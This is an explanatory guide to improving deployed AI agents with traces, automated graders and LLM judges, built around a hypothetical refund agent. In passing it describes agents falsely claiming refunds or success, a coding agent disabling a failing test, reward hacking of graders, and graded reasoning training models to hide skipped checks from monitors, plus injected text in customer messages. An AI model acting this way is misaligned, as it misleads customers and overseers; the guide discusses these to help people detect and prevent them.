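# Improving deployed AI agents with automated graders and real user data

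## What the improvement loop is and why teams build it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a database search or a payment system. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and review contracts. An agent that serves real users leaves a record of what it does, and some companies use those records in an improvement loop. Software scores the records, the company changes the agent based on the scores, and the process repeats with records from the new version.

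A hypothetical online shop has a support agent that handles refund requests. The agent can look up an order, read the refund policy, issue a refund or transfer the customer to a staff member. It handles 10,000 requests a week, and the support team has time to read about 200 of those conversations, or 2%. To learn about the other 98%, the team depends on complaints or on software that reviews the conversations.

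### The parts and their names

The harness is everything around the model that shapes the agent: instructions, tools, rules that route requests between components, and checks on the output. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex*, a worked example for developers, uses the word this way. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states explicitly that scoring an agent means scoring the model and the harness together. If the refund agent quotes last year's policy, the fault may lie in the model or in an outdated policy file.

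A run is one attempt by the agent at one user's task, here handling a single refund request from the first message to the last. A trace is the full record of a run. According to OpenAI's *Evaluate agent workflows*, a trace includes every model call and tool call, the safety checks, and any handover to another agent.

A grader is any automatic procedure that scores a run. Some graders are ordinary software. In one of Anthropic's examples, code checks that an agent verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than $100. Code is poorly suited to assessing whether the agent explained its decision clearly, so for questions like that teams use an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the trace and applies written criteria.

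All of this is meant to estimate task success, which is whether the run did what the user and the operator needed. The agent's own account is weak evidence of success, since an agent may report that it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation. Graders can also be too harsh. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result than the test's designers had foreseen.

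The last term is the optimiser, meaning the person, program or training method that changes the agent to raise its score. An engineer who rewrites a prompt after reading last week's failures is an optimiser, and so is a program that tries fifty prompts overnight.

### The five steps

At the shop, one turn of the loop would go like this.

1. Record live runs. The shop stores the trace of each conversation, along with what happened in the payment system.
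2. Grade them. Code checks and an LLM judge score every trace, or as many as the budget allows.
3. Change the agent. The optimiser looks for a pattern in the failures, say that the agent misreads delivery dates and refuses valid claims, and alters the instructions, a tool or the model.
4. Test the change. The new version works through stored cases before it meets a customer. *Pioneer Agent* (2026), which describes a system that retrains small language models from graded traces, sets two conditions: the new version must do better on the runs that failed, and the damage to runs that used to pass must stay under a fixed limit.
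5. Release it. Customers begin to talk to the new version, often only some of them at first, and their conversations are the material for the next turn.

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop in use at Keeta, a food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan, where the support agent also handles refunds. Keeta's own model serves some customers, and GPT-5.4, which Keeta wanted to replace, serves the rest. An outside model inspects the in-house model's conversations around the clock. Confirmed wrong decisions by the in-house model become training material. If a tool or an instruction was at fault, the people responsible for it fix it. Keeta then tests each candidate version on 559 simulated cases and compares it with GPT-5.4 on live customers, and a person approves the release.

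Teams differ in how much of the work they leave to people. OpenAI's example uses five runs of an analyst agent over a fictional company's files to produce a list of proposed changes. A developer can approve each change, or a team can connect the list to a system that deploys changes automatically. The customer-service loop in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) is more cautious. It sends live traces to review queues and to sets of cases for replay, and never uses them to rewrite the agent's rules or prompts directly.

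### Why a loop differs from a test

If a company grades its agent only once, as a test, a faulty grader gives it a mistaken idea of how good the agent is but doesn't change the agent. In an improvement loop, the company uses the scores to choose which version customers get next, so a grading error can lead it to release a worse version.

Suppose the shop's judge sees only the agent's messages, and passes any run in which the agent tells the customer that a refund is on its way. The current version really does settle 80% of requests. In another 4% it announces a refund that it never paid. The team has two new versions to choose from (all figures invented):

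| Version | Requests really settled | Refund announced, never paid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 80% | 4% | 84% |
| A | 83% | 3% | 86% |
| B | 76% | 14% | 90% |

The current version's score of 84% is four points too high, which is a minor problem if the team only uses the score to measure performance. If the team also uses the judge to choose the next release, it will ship B, which scores six points higher but leaves 400 more customers a week without a proper settlement. The next round then starts from B, and any change that makes the agent announce still more refunds will again look like an improvement.

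The score is S = T + E, where T is task success and E is the grader's error. Between two versions, the score changes by ΔS = ΔT + ΔE. The optimiser uses only ΔS, so it rewards an increase in error as much as an equal increase in task success. The size of the error therefore matters less than whether it differs between versions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the limiting case, in which a scorer that adds the same amount to every output's score still ranks the outputs correctly, however large that amount is.

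In practice, errors are seldom so even. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months spent running automatic prompt-rewriting on contract review, legal compliance and code assessment, and concludes that the loop "does not average evaluator error away, it ascends it". This is one engineer's experience on test suites of 9 to 100 cases, but the arithmetic of the refund example leads to the same conclusion without any data. Goodhart's law is the general principle that a measure can stop being a good measure when it becomes a target. Researchers call it reward hacking when an optimiser raises the score by exploiting a flaw in the measurement, without improving task success.

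### What the optimiser can change

An optimiser can change the text and tools around the model, the choice among several outputs, and the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

Text is the easiest to change and to undo. The shop can add a sentence to the agent's instructions, compare the old wording with the new, and go back to the old if complaints rise. But the effect of an edit can be hard to predict from reading it. Wahi notes that one line can change behaviour substantially, while a long addition may do very little. Wahi's category includes only lasting text (instructions, examples, stored memory), not tools, code or routing. This distinction matters because an edit that gives an agent access to the file system may also give it the answer key to its test, which nobody would detect by counting the words in the edit. Most teams nevertheless keep all of these in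 one harness and change them together.

In selection, the agent drafts several answers, a grader scores each one, and the system sends the one with the highest score. The model and its instructions stay the same. More drafts raise the chance of getting a good answer, but also of getting a rare bad answer that the grader scores highest. If 1% of drafts are flawed in this way, a set of 16 will contain at least one about 15% of the time. When an agent takes actions, such as paying the shop's refunds, the system has to select before the agent acts, because it can't practically carry out every option and then choose one.

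Training the weights can make previously very unlikely behaviour common across all future requests, and nobody can tell what changed by inspecting the weights afterwards. Training is also easy to get wrong with little data. Jiang and colleagues had a few hundred corrected failures to train on, and two standard methods broke the model. One made it emit tool calls endlessly. The other produced an agent that handed customers to a human in the first turn and passed 15.1% of the simulated cases, down from 95.2% for the previous version. A third method, which the company adopted, kept the pass rate at 94.1%.

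### The case for building one

Many teams test agents on simulated customers, but builders' main complaint about simulation is that it doesn't represent people accurately. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) makes this point about Composer, the coding model of the software company Cursor. It reports that the person directing the model is much harder to simulate than the computer the model works on, and that training on real use removes the need to simulate either. Business rules and unusual cases also keep changing after release, while the agent does not. *Agent Gym* (2026) aims to solve this problem, which also makes fixed test suites outdated.

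Keeta's figures lend this some support. After the first round of retraining, Jiang and colleagues' model improved its combined score on the offline tests from 93.3 to 94.4. But with live customers, it trailed GPT-5.4 by 8.0 points in satisfaction, compared with 4.6 for the previous version. Ratings were sparse in those weeks, so the drop may be due to chance. Still, a team with only the offline tests would have seen only the improvement.

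Teams also automate grading because there are too many conversations for people to read. If a fault affects 0.5% of the shop's refund runs, or 50 customers a week, a random weekly sample of 200 conversations will contain one such run on average, and in more than a third of weeks it will contain none. Graders that cover all 10,000 runs will process all 50 faulty ones, though they may miss the fault. Some products have far more traffic than people could review: Cursor says its code-completion model handles over 400 million requests a day. At that scale, even automatic reading gets expensive. *TraceDance* (2026), which builds tests from deployment traces, treats a full review by a language model as too costly, so it searches the traces with code first and uses a model only to confirm the matches.

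Teams also build the loop for speed. Without it, Anthropic says, they wait for complaints, reproduce the fault by hand, fix it and hope that nothing else broke. Keeta's versions came one to four weeks apart, and Cursor releases a new version of Composer as often as every five hours. Keeta also wanted to cut costs. It reports that fully replacing GPT-5.4 cuts the serving cost of each order that needs support by 70.5%, excluding the cost of research and additional operations staff.

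However, a fault found in live runs has already reached a user, and live runs don't come with correct answers to grade against. Someone who writes a simulated refund case also writes down the right decision, but when a real customer claims that a parcel never arrived, the trace may not show whether the claim is true. Live data are more realistic than simulated data but harder to score, so the argument for the loop depends heavily on how good the graders are.

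### How the practice developed

The loop grew out of training on human preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in this method a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues published work on using general-purpose language models as judges that follow written criteria. *AgentDevel* (2026) credits that work with making such scoring scalable and documenting its biases, including a preference for longer answers. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), judges' verdicts now also serve as reward signals in training. Vendors began to sell the pieces as a kit. OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) offered grading of whole traces, automatic rewriting of prompts from human notes and grader results, and custom graders for training. In June 2026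 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw two of the kit's products, Agent Builder and Evals, from 30 November. It now points developers who want to keep their workflows as code to its Agents SDK, a programming library. The automated loops of 2026, including Pioneer Agent and Keeta's, combine grading, diagnosis and retraining in one process.

Ordinary practice was still well behind this in 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study that ran from April to November of that year, surveyed the builders of 86 agents in production or pilot use. Human evaluation was the main method for 74%, 79% wrote their prompts by hand, and 70% used off-the-shelf models without changing the weights. The sample probably overrepresents the researchers' own professional circles, and the findings may already be out of date. But interviews in *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026)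 also found that practitioners wanted automated evaluation at scale while still relying on their own intuition, user feedback and experts.

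## Recording live runs and writing the graders

### What a trace has to contain

A grader can only assess what the trace contains. If the shop keeps the conversation but not the payment record, nobody can check later whether it paid a promised refund. So the team has to decide what to record before it knows which faults it will look for.

Besides messages and tool calls, the traces behind *TraceDance* include the system instructions, tool definitions, tool results and text that the harness inserts into the conversation. Harnesses send reminders and scheduled prompts to the model under the same "user" label as a person's messages. The traces came from two harnesses, Claude Code for programming and OpenClaw for everyday work such as messaging and scheduling. People wrote 74.8% of the "user" messages in Claude Code but only 30.8% in OpenClaw, so a judge that treated every "user" message as the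 user's own words would be wrong about most of them in OpenClaw.

For one refund run, the shop would store:

- every message in order, with the time and the true author (customer, agent, harness or staff)
- every tool call with its arguments, and the full result or error message
- the payment system's entries for the order, with the time of each and who made it
- the refund policy that applied on that date
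- the exact versions of the model, the instructions, the tools and the routing rules
- an identifier that links the run to later events, such as a second complaint about the same order

The versions let the team trace a change in the results to its cause. If refusals jump on a Tuesday, the team needs to know whether the model or the prompt changed on Monday. A product name is too imprecise, since OpenAI's retirement schedule lists two dated versions of GPT-4o. Recording only a pointer to a prompt on another company's server is also risky. OpenAI let developers store prompts on its platform and call them by an identifier, but in June 2026 it announced that the service would shut down on 30 November. After that, a trace with only the identifier would no longer show the agent's instructions. The shop can easily avoid this by storing its own copy of each distinct prompt once and putting a short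 fingerprint of it in every trace.

Traces also need protection from editing. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, recommend keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Write-once storage prevents accidental edits and lets investigators rely on the transcripts after an incident.

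### Consent and personal data

Refund conversations contain names, addresses and sometimes a medical reason for a return. Customers share these details to get their money back, and improving the agent is a different purpose. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent, which customers can withdraw. The shop should therefore tell customers how it uses their conversations and store each customer's choice with the trace, so that grading and training programs can skip runs they aren't allowed to use.

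Honouring a withdrawal is hard because traces get copied. One conversation may end up in a reviewer's spreadsheet, a set of test cases and a batch of training data, and the shop can find all the copies only if each carries the identifier of the original trace. The shop has no practical way to delete a conversation from a model's weights, so it has to remove personal data before training. Logs in write-once storage can't be erased either, so the usual solution is to keep personal details in a separate store that the shop can erase and put only placeholders in the log.

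Even without names, an order number or an unusual story in a trace can identify the customer, and the Regulation counts data as personal if someone can link it back to a person with additional information. Crude removal can also destroy evidence. If software deletes every date, for example, no grader can check whether a claim met a 30-day limit. It's better to use the same placeholder for the same person throughout a trace and shift all its dates by the same number of days, which preserves the intervals. Code checks can run on the original records inside the shop's own systems, so only the cleaned copy has to go to an outside model.

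Passwords and access keys need the same care. *TraceDance* includes 145 test cases about agents exposing credentials or other sensitive information. The researchers report that they de-identified every session before using it and followed the products' terms of service, but they don't describe the procedure, so readers can't judge how thorough it was. They also kept the traces private, which protects the users but prevents outsiders from rebuilding the tests.

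### Which runs to grade

Suppose that 2,000 of the shop's 10,000 weekly requests fail, as in the earlier example of a version that settles 80%. A simple filter flags 1,000 runs in which a tool returned an error, the conversation ran long or the customer wrote again within days. Of these, 600 are failures. A reviewer who reads 200 flagged runs will find about 120 failures, compared with about 40 in a random 200. Reading flagged runs is therefore a better use of a day for someone who wants material to learn from.

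The flagged runs can't be used to measure how often the agent fails. The reviewer would find a failure rate of 60% in them, three times the true figure, and that rate depends on the filter as much as on the agent. It rises when the team improves the filter, even if the agent hasn't changed. If the team fixes the kinds of failure that the filter catches, the rate falls, but the 1,400 failures outside the flagged group may continue.

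A random sample doesn't have this problem, because every run has the same chance of being included, but its estimate of the failure rate is imprecise. With n runs and an observed failure rate p, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n). For 200 runs and a rate of 20%, the margin is 5.5 percentage points, too wide to detect a three-point improvement in one week. Halving it requires reading four times as many runs.

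The team can combine the two groups if it also draws a random sample from the runs that the filter passed over. It then weights each group's failure rate by the group's share of traffic:

0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 15.6% = 20%

This only works if the draw within each group is random and the team knows the size of both groups. The safest routine is to draw the random sample before anyone runs a filter, and to record how each graded run was chosen. Runs that customers rated or complained about belong with the targeted ones, since only some customers respond.

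Some targeting methods are more elaborate. LASER, described on OpenAI's alignment research blog, combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth evaluating. In *TraceDance*, a developer describes an unwanted behaviour in plain language, such as repeating a failed command unchanged. A model turns the description into a search program, and a cheap model confirms the matches. In a collection of 252,557 sessions, each successful request took an average of 128,297 session scans, including repeats, sent 706 candidates to the cheap model, and produced about 40 test cases.

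The researchers compared this search with simpler methods on three behaviours, giving each method 10 million tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure and price text). Their search found 57 confirmed sessions on average, compared with 37 for a keyword search and 17 for a model reading sessions directly. It can't find behaviour that leaves no mark a program can search for. Nine leading models passed only 26.7% of the resulting tests on average. Because the tests come from moments where an agent went wrong, *TraceDance* states that these pass rates don't measure how often a behaviour occurs.

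### Reading failures before writing graders

Teams should not start by writing a judge for each quality on a list, such as helpfulness, accuracy and tone, because nobody can list in advance what will go wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, during internal use, failed in ways the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures before restoring access to a limited group.

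At the shop, somebody who knows refunds well would read about 100 failed runs and write a short note on the first thing that went wrong in each. The first error matters most because later ones often follow from it. An agent that opens the wrong order will go on to misread the delivery date and refuse the claim, and three notes about one mistake would distort the count. The reader then sorts the notes into kinds (figures invented):

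| Kind of failure | Runs out of 100 | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Refused a valid claim after misreading the delivery date | 31 | Writes a code check on the dates |
| Announced a refund and never paid it | 20 | Writes a code check against the payment system |
| Misapplied the policy to the customer's reason | 18 | Writes a judge question |
| Left the customer unsure what would happen next | 14 | Writes a judge question |
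| Quoted last year's policy | 9 | Replaces the file |
| Various, once or twice each | 8 | Waits for more cases |

A grader that judged tone would have missed the two largest groups of failures. The outdated policy file needs fixing, and a grader for it would only keep confirming a known fault. Some rare failures also deserve a grader. A refund to the wrong person's account, for example, may turn up only once in 100 failures, but each case costs money and exposes a customer's data. The person reading the runs can stop when another 20 or so show no new kind of failure.

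Models can do some of this reading. *TraceDance* set aside 20,000 sessions for it and built its tests only from the other 232,557. A cheap model extracted possible faults, a stronger one grouped them, and people chose the recurring kinds that a program could search for. They kept 28, of which 13 concerned the agent's actions, 10 its response to a failure and 5 its claims about finished work. People reviewed each definition along with the sessions it retrieved.

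a person's reading to find more, because a general-purpose model doesn't know the shop's unwritten rules.

OpenAI also recommends studying traces while the agent's behaviour is still unclear, and moving to fixed sets of test cases once the team knows what a good run looks like.

### Outcome, path or single step

An outcome grader checks the final state after a run ends. For the shop, it checks that the right amount is in the right account, or that a refusal was justified. This lets the agent choose how to do the task, but the grader can't detect harm along the way. For example, a coding agent may write an access key into a log before finishing its task, or disable a failing test so that the test suite passes.

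A path grader checks the steps an agent takes, and it can easily be too strict. If it requires the agent to read the policy before opening the customer's order, an agent that opens the order first and then reads the policy fails for no good reason. Path checks work best on steps that matter in themselves, such as confirming the customer's identity before making a payment. Most of the questions OpenAI suggests are about the path, such as whether the agent picked the right tool and whether it handed over when it should have.

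*TraceDance* cuts a trace just before the turn where the agent went wrong, gives another model everything up to that point and grades only the next turn. For example, it cuts right after the error message if the agent responded badly to an error, or between the work and the claim if the agent falsely claimed success. Nobody has to rebuild the payment system or simulate a customer, so the test is easy to repeat for every new version. But no action takes effect, and the test can't show whether the agent would have noticed its mistake in a later turn.

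The choice between outcome graders and single-step tests affects which model looks best. GPT-5.6 Sol has higher published scores than DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 on tests of task completion, but it did no better than either on these single-step tests. Across all nine models, the average pass rate was 67.9% when the next step only required a well-formed tool call, and 8.1% when it required a check before proceeding. Outcome graders are most important for choosing a release, while single-step tests are more useful for finding what to repair.

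### Code checks, judges and judges with tools

Code should answer any question that a fixed rule can settle from the stored fields. It gives the same answer every time and costs almost nothing to run, but it also repeats its author's mistakes. One *TraceDance* search was for agents that install a software library and forget to add it to the project's list of dependencies. The first version of the program matched only sessions with a later edit to that list, so it missed every agent that never made one. Correcting this raised the number of matching sessions from 3 to 32.

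Some distinctions can't be written as rules. The same system dropped its search for file paths that an agent had wrongly written into code, because its programs couldn't tell them from acceptable ones. An LLM judge is the natural choice for such cases if it answers a narrow question and cites its evidence. In *TraceDance*, the model that confirms matches must tie every sentence of evidence to a particular event in the trace and may not fill gaps by inference. The shop could put the same requirement in its rubric.

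A judge can also have its own tools, for instance to look up the courier's delivery record before deciding. Tools help with questions that nobody foresaw when designing the trace, but they make grading slower and less repeatable, since two gradings of the same run may follow different searches. The records may also have changed since the run, so a judge that opens the policy page in October may grade a September run against a rule that didn't exist yet. And a customer's message may contain text that the judge treats as an instruction, which is riskier when the judge can act on it. If the team already knows which record settles the question, ordinary software should fetch it and attach it to the trace. Read-only lookups by the judge are then worthwhile for the cases that remain unclear.

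### Scales, reference answers and panels

A scale gives more information than a pass/fail verdict, but only if graders agree on what each score means. The rubrics in *TraceDance* run from 0 to 5, and a response passes if the average score from three judges is at least 4. When two people scored the same response, they gave the same score 46.4% of the time. Their most common complaint about the rubrics was that the boundaries between neighbouring scores were unclear.

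The pass rate also depends on the cut-off. Counting an average of 3 as a pass would have raised the rate for checking before proceeding from 8.1% to 26.8%, but would not have changed the ranking of the broad groups of behaviour. A single cut-off also hides why a response failed. The researchers classified 57% of the failing responses as having avoided the unwanted behaviour but fallen short on something else. Several pass-or-fail questions are easier to interpret than one scale when choosing between releases. Each should allow the answer "cannot tell", so that the judge doesn't have to guess.

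A reference answer gives the judge the right result to compare against. This makes grading more reliable when there is only one right result, such as the amount of a refund, but live runs don't come with reference answers. A judge can also mark down a good answer that nobody anticipated because it differs from the reference. *TraceDance* instead gives its judges the context and a rubric that allows for different good responses. The shop can take a middle course by calculating parts of the answer, such as whether the claim met the deadline, and letting the judge assess the rest against the policy.

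The evidence for using several judges is modest. *TraceDance* used a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and compared their verdicts on 84 cases with those of two people per case, for a total of 168 comparisons. The panel agreed with the people 81.0% of the time and the best single judge 79.8%, a difference of two comparisons. Agreement is also a weak measure here, because the people failed so many responses that a grader that failed every one would have agreed with them 83.3% of the time.

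Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning agreement at the level of chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The panel's kappa was 0.40, compared with 0.22 to 0.35 for single judges and 0.31 between the two people. The researchers take this as support for their grading, but the people's own agreement was low, so matching it is weak support. People had also failed more than half of the responses that the panel passed. All three judges were more lenient than people on average, and averaging can't remove an error that the judges share. The shop would probably gain more by checking one judge carefully than by paying for three. If it does use several, the runs they disagree on are good ones for a person to read.

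### Whether the judge should see the agent's reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI's *Trace grading* counts reasoning steps as part of a trace. These steps are valuable for diagnosis because they may show, for example, that the agent refused a claim because it read 03/04 as 3 April instead of 4 March, which the customer would never learn from the messages.

When scoring a run, a judge that reads the agent's reasoning may excuse a wrong action because the justification sounds plausible. Reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score, creates a larger problem. If the grader marks down runs in which the agent's reasoning mentions skipping a check, training favours performing the check, but also skipping it without mentioning it. People who monitor the reasoning for signs of trouble would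 then get no warning of the skipped check.

To address this danger, OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring, The Indian Express reports. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists the item as preventing training on chain-of-thought, the usual name for such reasoning. The two accounts are compatible, because if a grader reads the reasoning and its score is used in training, the model is in effect being trained on its reasoning, even if no one intended it.

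The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning and exclude deployed agents. An engineer who rewrites a prompt after looking at scores puts far less pressure on the agent's reasoning than thousands of training steps would. But a team may later train on the traces it graded for prompt edits. The shop can prepare for that by giving the scoring judge only the messages, tool calls and results. A separate monitor can read the reasoning and report to people, as long as its findings don't affect the score.

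### A rubric for the refund agent

At the end of each run, the agent submits an outcome ("refunded", "refused" or "transferred"), the amount of any refund and the reason for any refusal. The shop can turn its table of failures into five grading items. Code applies the first three to the original records, and the judge answers the last two from the cleaned trace, with the policy and the payment entries attached.

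1. Payment matches outcome (code). Pass if the agent filed "refunded" and the payment system shows exactly one refund during the run, for the filed amount. Pass if the agent filed "refused" or "transferred" and the system shows no refund. Fail otherwise.
2. Right customer and amount (code). This applies only if the agent paid a refund. Pass if the agent looked up the order before paying, the order belongs to the customer's account, the money went to the original payment method and total refunds don't exceed the price paid. Fail otherwise.
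3. Deadline (code). Count the days from delivery to the customer's first message. Fail if the agent refused the claim as late at 30 days or fewer. Fail if it paid at more than 30 days without a staff member's approval. Pass otherwise.
4. Decision fits the reason (judge). "Read the customer's reason and the attached policy. Does the policy permit the agent's decision? Ignore the deadline. Pass if a clause permits the decision and the agent obtained any evidence that the clause requires. Fail if no clause permits it, or if the agent transferred a case that the policy tells it to settle. Answer 'cannot tell' if the decision depends on a fact missing from the trace. Cite the clause and the messages you relied on, then give your verdict."
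5. Accurate and clear messages (judge). "Compare the agent's messages with the tool results and payment entries. Pass if every statement about the refund is true and the customer could learn the decision, the reason for it and what happens next. Fail if a statement is false or any of these is missing. Answer 'cannot tell' if the records don't settle whether a statement is true. Give no credit for length, politeness or apologies. Cite the messages you relied on, then give your verdict."

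A run passes only if it passes every item that applies. If the team averaged the items instead, a run in which the agent filed and announced a refund that never went out could score 50%. The first and fifth items would fail and the second wouldn't apply, but the third and fourth could still pass. The team stores the five results separately to see which fault a change has affected. A run with a "cannot tell" result goes to a person and doesn't count as a pass in the meantime.

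This rubric would have caught version B from the earlier example, which announced refunds that it never paid. If the agent files "refunded" without paying, the first item fails. If it files "transferred" but tells the customer that the money is on its way, the fifth item should fail. If a customer disputes a delivery, the fourth item tests only whether the agent followed the policy for such cases.

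### What grading costs

Suppose the average trace is 8,000 tokens long and the judge model costs $2 per million tokens. Grading all 10,000 weekly runs, or 80 million tokens, would cost $160. A person who needs ten minutes per run would take about 1,667 hours to grade them all, or more than 40 full-time weeks, and about 33 hours to grade the random sample of 200.

The $160 doesn't include the judge's written answers, and the total can grow quickly. Asking the two judge questions in separate calls doubles it, and using a panel of three judges triples that to $960. A judge that makes five lookups may have to reread the trace each time, which multiplies the basic cost by about six. Real traces can also be much longer. The sessions in *TraceDance* ended with an average of 62,309 tokens of context in Claude Code and 43,020 in OpenClaw. At those lengths, a single pass over 10,000 runs would cost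 about $1,250 for Claude Code and $860 for OpenClaw.

These lengths explain why the researchers searched with code first. At $2 per million tokens, reading the whole collection once would cost roughly $24,600, and each new question would require another reading. Building a set of tests by their method used 25 million tokens on average, or about $50 at the same price. The shop has far fewer traces, and they are shorter, so the judge's fees are minor. The 33 hours of human reading probably cost more, but the team still needs those verdicts to check whether the judge is right.

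### OpenAI's hosted tool and its closure

OpenAI offered much of this as a hosted service. A developer could open a stored trace in the company's dashboard, write a grader and run it. To grade many traces, the developer selected "Grade all", which opened the dashboard of the Evals product, then set criteria and ran them in bulk.

OpenAI has been closing Evals. *OpenAI's June 2026 Platform Deprecations* (Vaughan, 2026) says the product would become read-only on 31 October 2026. On 18 November, OpenAI's list showed the Evals dashboard, programming interface and graders as read-only, with shutdown planned for 30 November. The list predates the shutdown, so it does not confirm that it took place. Trace grading has no separate entry on the list, but "Grade all" depends on the dashboard. OpenAI directs customers to Promptfoo, another evaluation tool.

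A rubric made of ordinary code and plain text is easy to move to another tool if the team keeps its own copies of the traces and human labels. Replacing the judge model is more disruptive. When *TraceDance* removed GPT-5.6 Sol from its panel of judges, Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate rose from 32.4% to 42.1%, although the responses and rubrics were the same. Such replacements are routine. OpenAI, for example, plans to retire GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and promises only six months' notice for its generally available models. A team that has to change its judge should first run the old and new models on the same traces, so that it doesn't mistake a difference between the judges for a change in the agent.

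## Checking the graders against human judgement

The shop's judge grades 10,000 refund runs a week, and nobody knows yet how often it is right. To find out, people grade some of the same runs and the team compares their verdicts with the judge's.

### Collecting the labels

The shop can check the judge on the 200 runs it draws at random each week. Someone who knows refunds well applies the judge's rubric to the same evidence and records a verdict for each item. Picking 100 runs that the judge passed and 100 that it failed would turn up more disputed cases, but the team would have to weight the two groups, as it does with flagged runs.

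The question reviewers answer matters as much as their expertise. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three laypeople rate 150 conversations between customer-service agents and simulated customers. The researchers knew which conversations had succeeded because the test they came from checks the final state of a database, but the raters did not know. Of the 40 conversations the panel rated satisfying, 23 (57.5%) had failed. The failure rate across all 150 was 57.3%, so a good rating did not help predict success.

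Two LLM judges reproduced these ratings closely, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.83. A team could therefore have validated a judge against people and still measured the wrong thing. A judge with a different prompt did better on a larger set of runs. The prompt included the tool calls and asked whether the agent had followed the policy and resolved the task. Of the runs this judge accepted, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all runs. The shop's reviewers should likewise see the payment entries and answer whether the run did what the customer and the shop needed.

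Reviewers should not see the judge's verdict before giving their own. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the labelling form displayed the verdict, and the researchers acknowledge that this draws people towards agreeing with it. *PAST-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents, avoided this by having two people score 48 samples with the judge's rubric and evidence, but without seeing the judge's score, the model's name or each other's scores. The shop should also hide which version of the agent is being scored, because a reviewer who built the new version may want it to win.

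Labels can be wrong or incomplete too. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), researchers reread 25 answers that a judge had apparently faulted by mistake, and found no clear false alarm. In 22 cases the judge had found a real error that the label didn't cover, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear. Wahi describes a program that converted reviewers' notes on contracts into labels. It marked a clause compliant whenever expected text was missing, even if the reviewer had written that the clause broke the rules.

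Someone should reread the runs where the judge and the reviewer disagree before counting them against the judge. The team should also reread some of the runs where the two agree, because checking only the disagreements misses any mistakes they share and so overstates the judge's accuracy.

### When reviewers disagree or change their minds

A second person should independently label some of the runs, perhaps 50 of the 200. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge's agreement with people means little unless you know how well people agree with each other. In *PAST-Bench*, the two reviewers came within 0.25 of each other on 97.9% of samples, but the judge came that close to their average on only 68.8%, so a second person was clearly a better grader than the judge there.

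*SkillForgeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents follow written procedures, gives a more favourable result. On 941 decisions about agent runs, the judge disagreed with a person on about 3.5% and with itself, when repeated, on 3.3%. *iPrefBench* (2026) reports similar agreement, 95.7%, for agents that operate a phone. But only one person labelled each run, so nobody can tell how often a second person would have disagreed.

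Averaging can hide a disagreement between reviewers. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners gave the same Thai bar-exam answer 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave it 1 did so because it omitted the decisive section of the law. Three LLM judges gave it between 5.5 and 6, close to the examiners' average of 5.3, although no examiner gave a mark in that range. If the shop's reviewers disagree like this, they need to settle what the rubric requires before they can test a judge against it.

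Some disagreements can't be resolved this way. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GrowLoop*, asked experts to rate how human-like a chatbot's replies were, and the experts were unanimous on only about half of them. One person may find a short reply cold while another finds it tactful. Their system has to match the human ratings where people agree, and only has to give a reasonable verdict where they don't. This is a sensible way to revise a rubric, but a team that reports the judge's accuracy only on unanimous cases leaves out the hardest ones.

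Reviewers' standards also shift as they read. Shankar and colleagues (2024) called this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover their criteria by grading. A reviewer at the shop might at first pass any message that promises a refund "soon", then start to require a date after reading a dozen conversations in which customers wrote back to ask when. Her early and late labels follow different rules, so a judge that applies either rule consistently will appear to make mistakes.

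The shop can expect this and treat the first batch of labels as practice. Once the reviewers have settled the rubric, they relabel that batch and store the rubric's version with every label. They should also read runs from different versions of the agent in shuffled order. If they graded the old version in the first week and the new one in the second, a reviewer who had become stricter would make the new version look worse.

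### Comparing the judge with people

Suppose that the shop labels 200 randomly drawn runs in September, with these results (figures invented):

| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 138 | 15 | 153 |
| Judge fails | 12 | 35 | 47 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Sensitivity, s, is the judge's pass rate on runs that people passed, here 138/150, or 0.92. The false-pass rate, f, is the judge's pass rate on runs that people failed, here 15/50, or 0.30. The judge and the people agree on 173 of the 200 runs, or 86.5%.

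The agreement figure looks good partly because most runs pass: a judge that passed everything would agree with these reviewers 75% of the time. The formula for Cohen's kappa shows how it allows for this:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected if the judge and the people kept their pass rates but assigned passes at random. For the shop, c = 0.765 × 0.75 + 0.235 × 0.25 = 0.6325, and kappa is 0.63.

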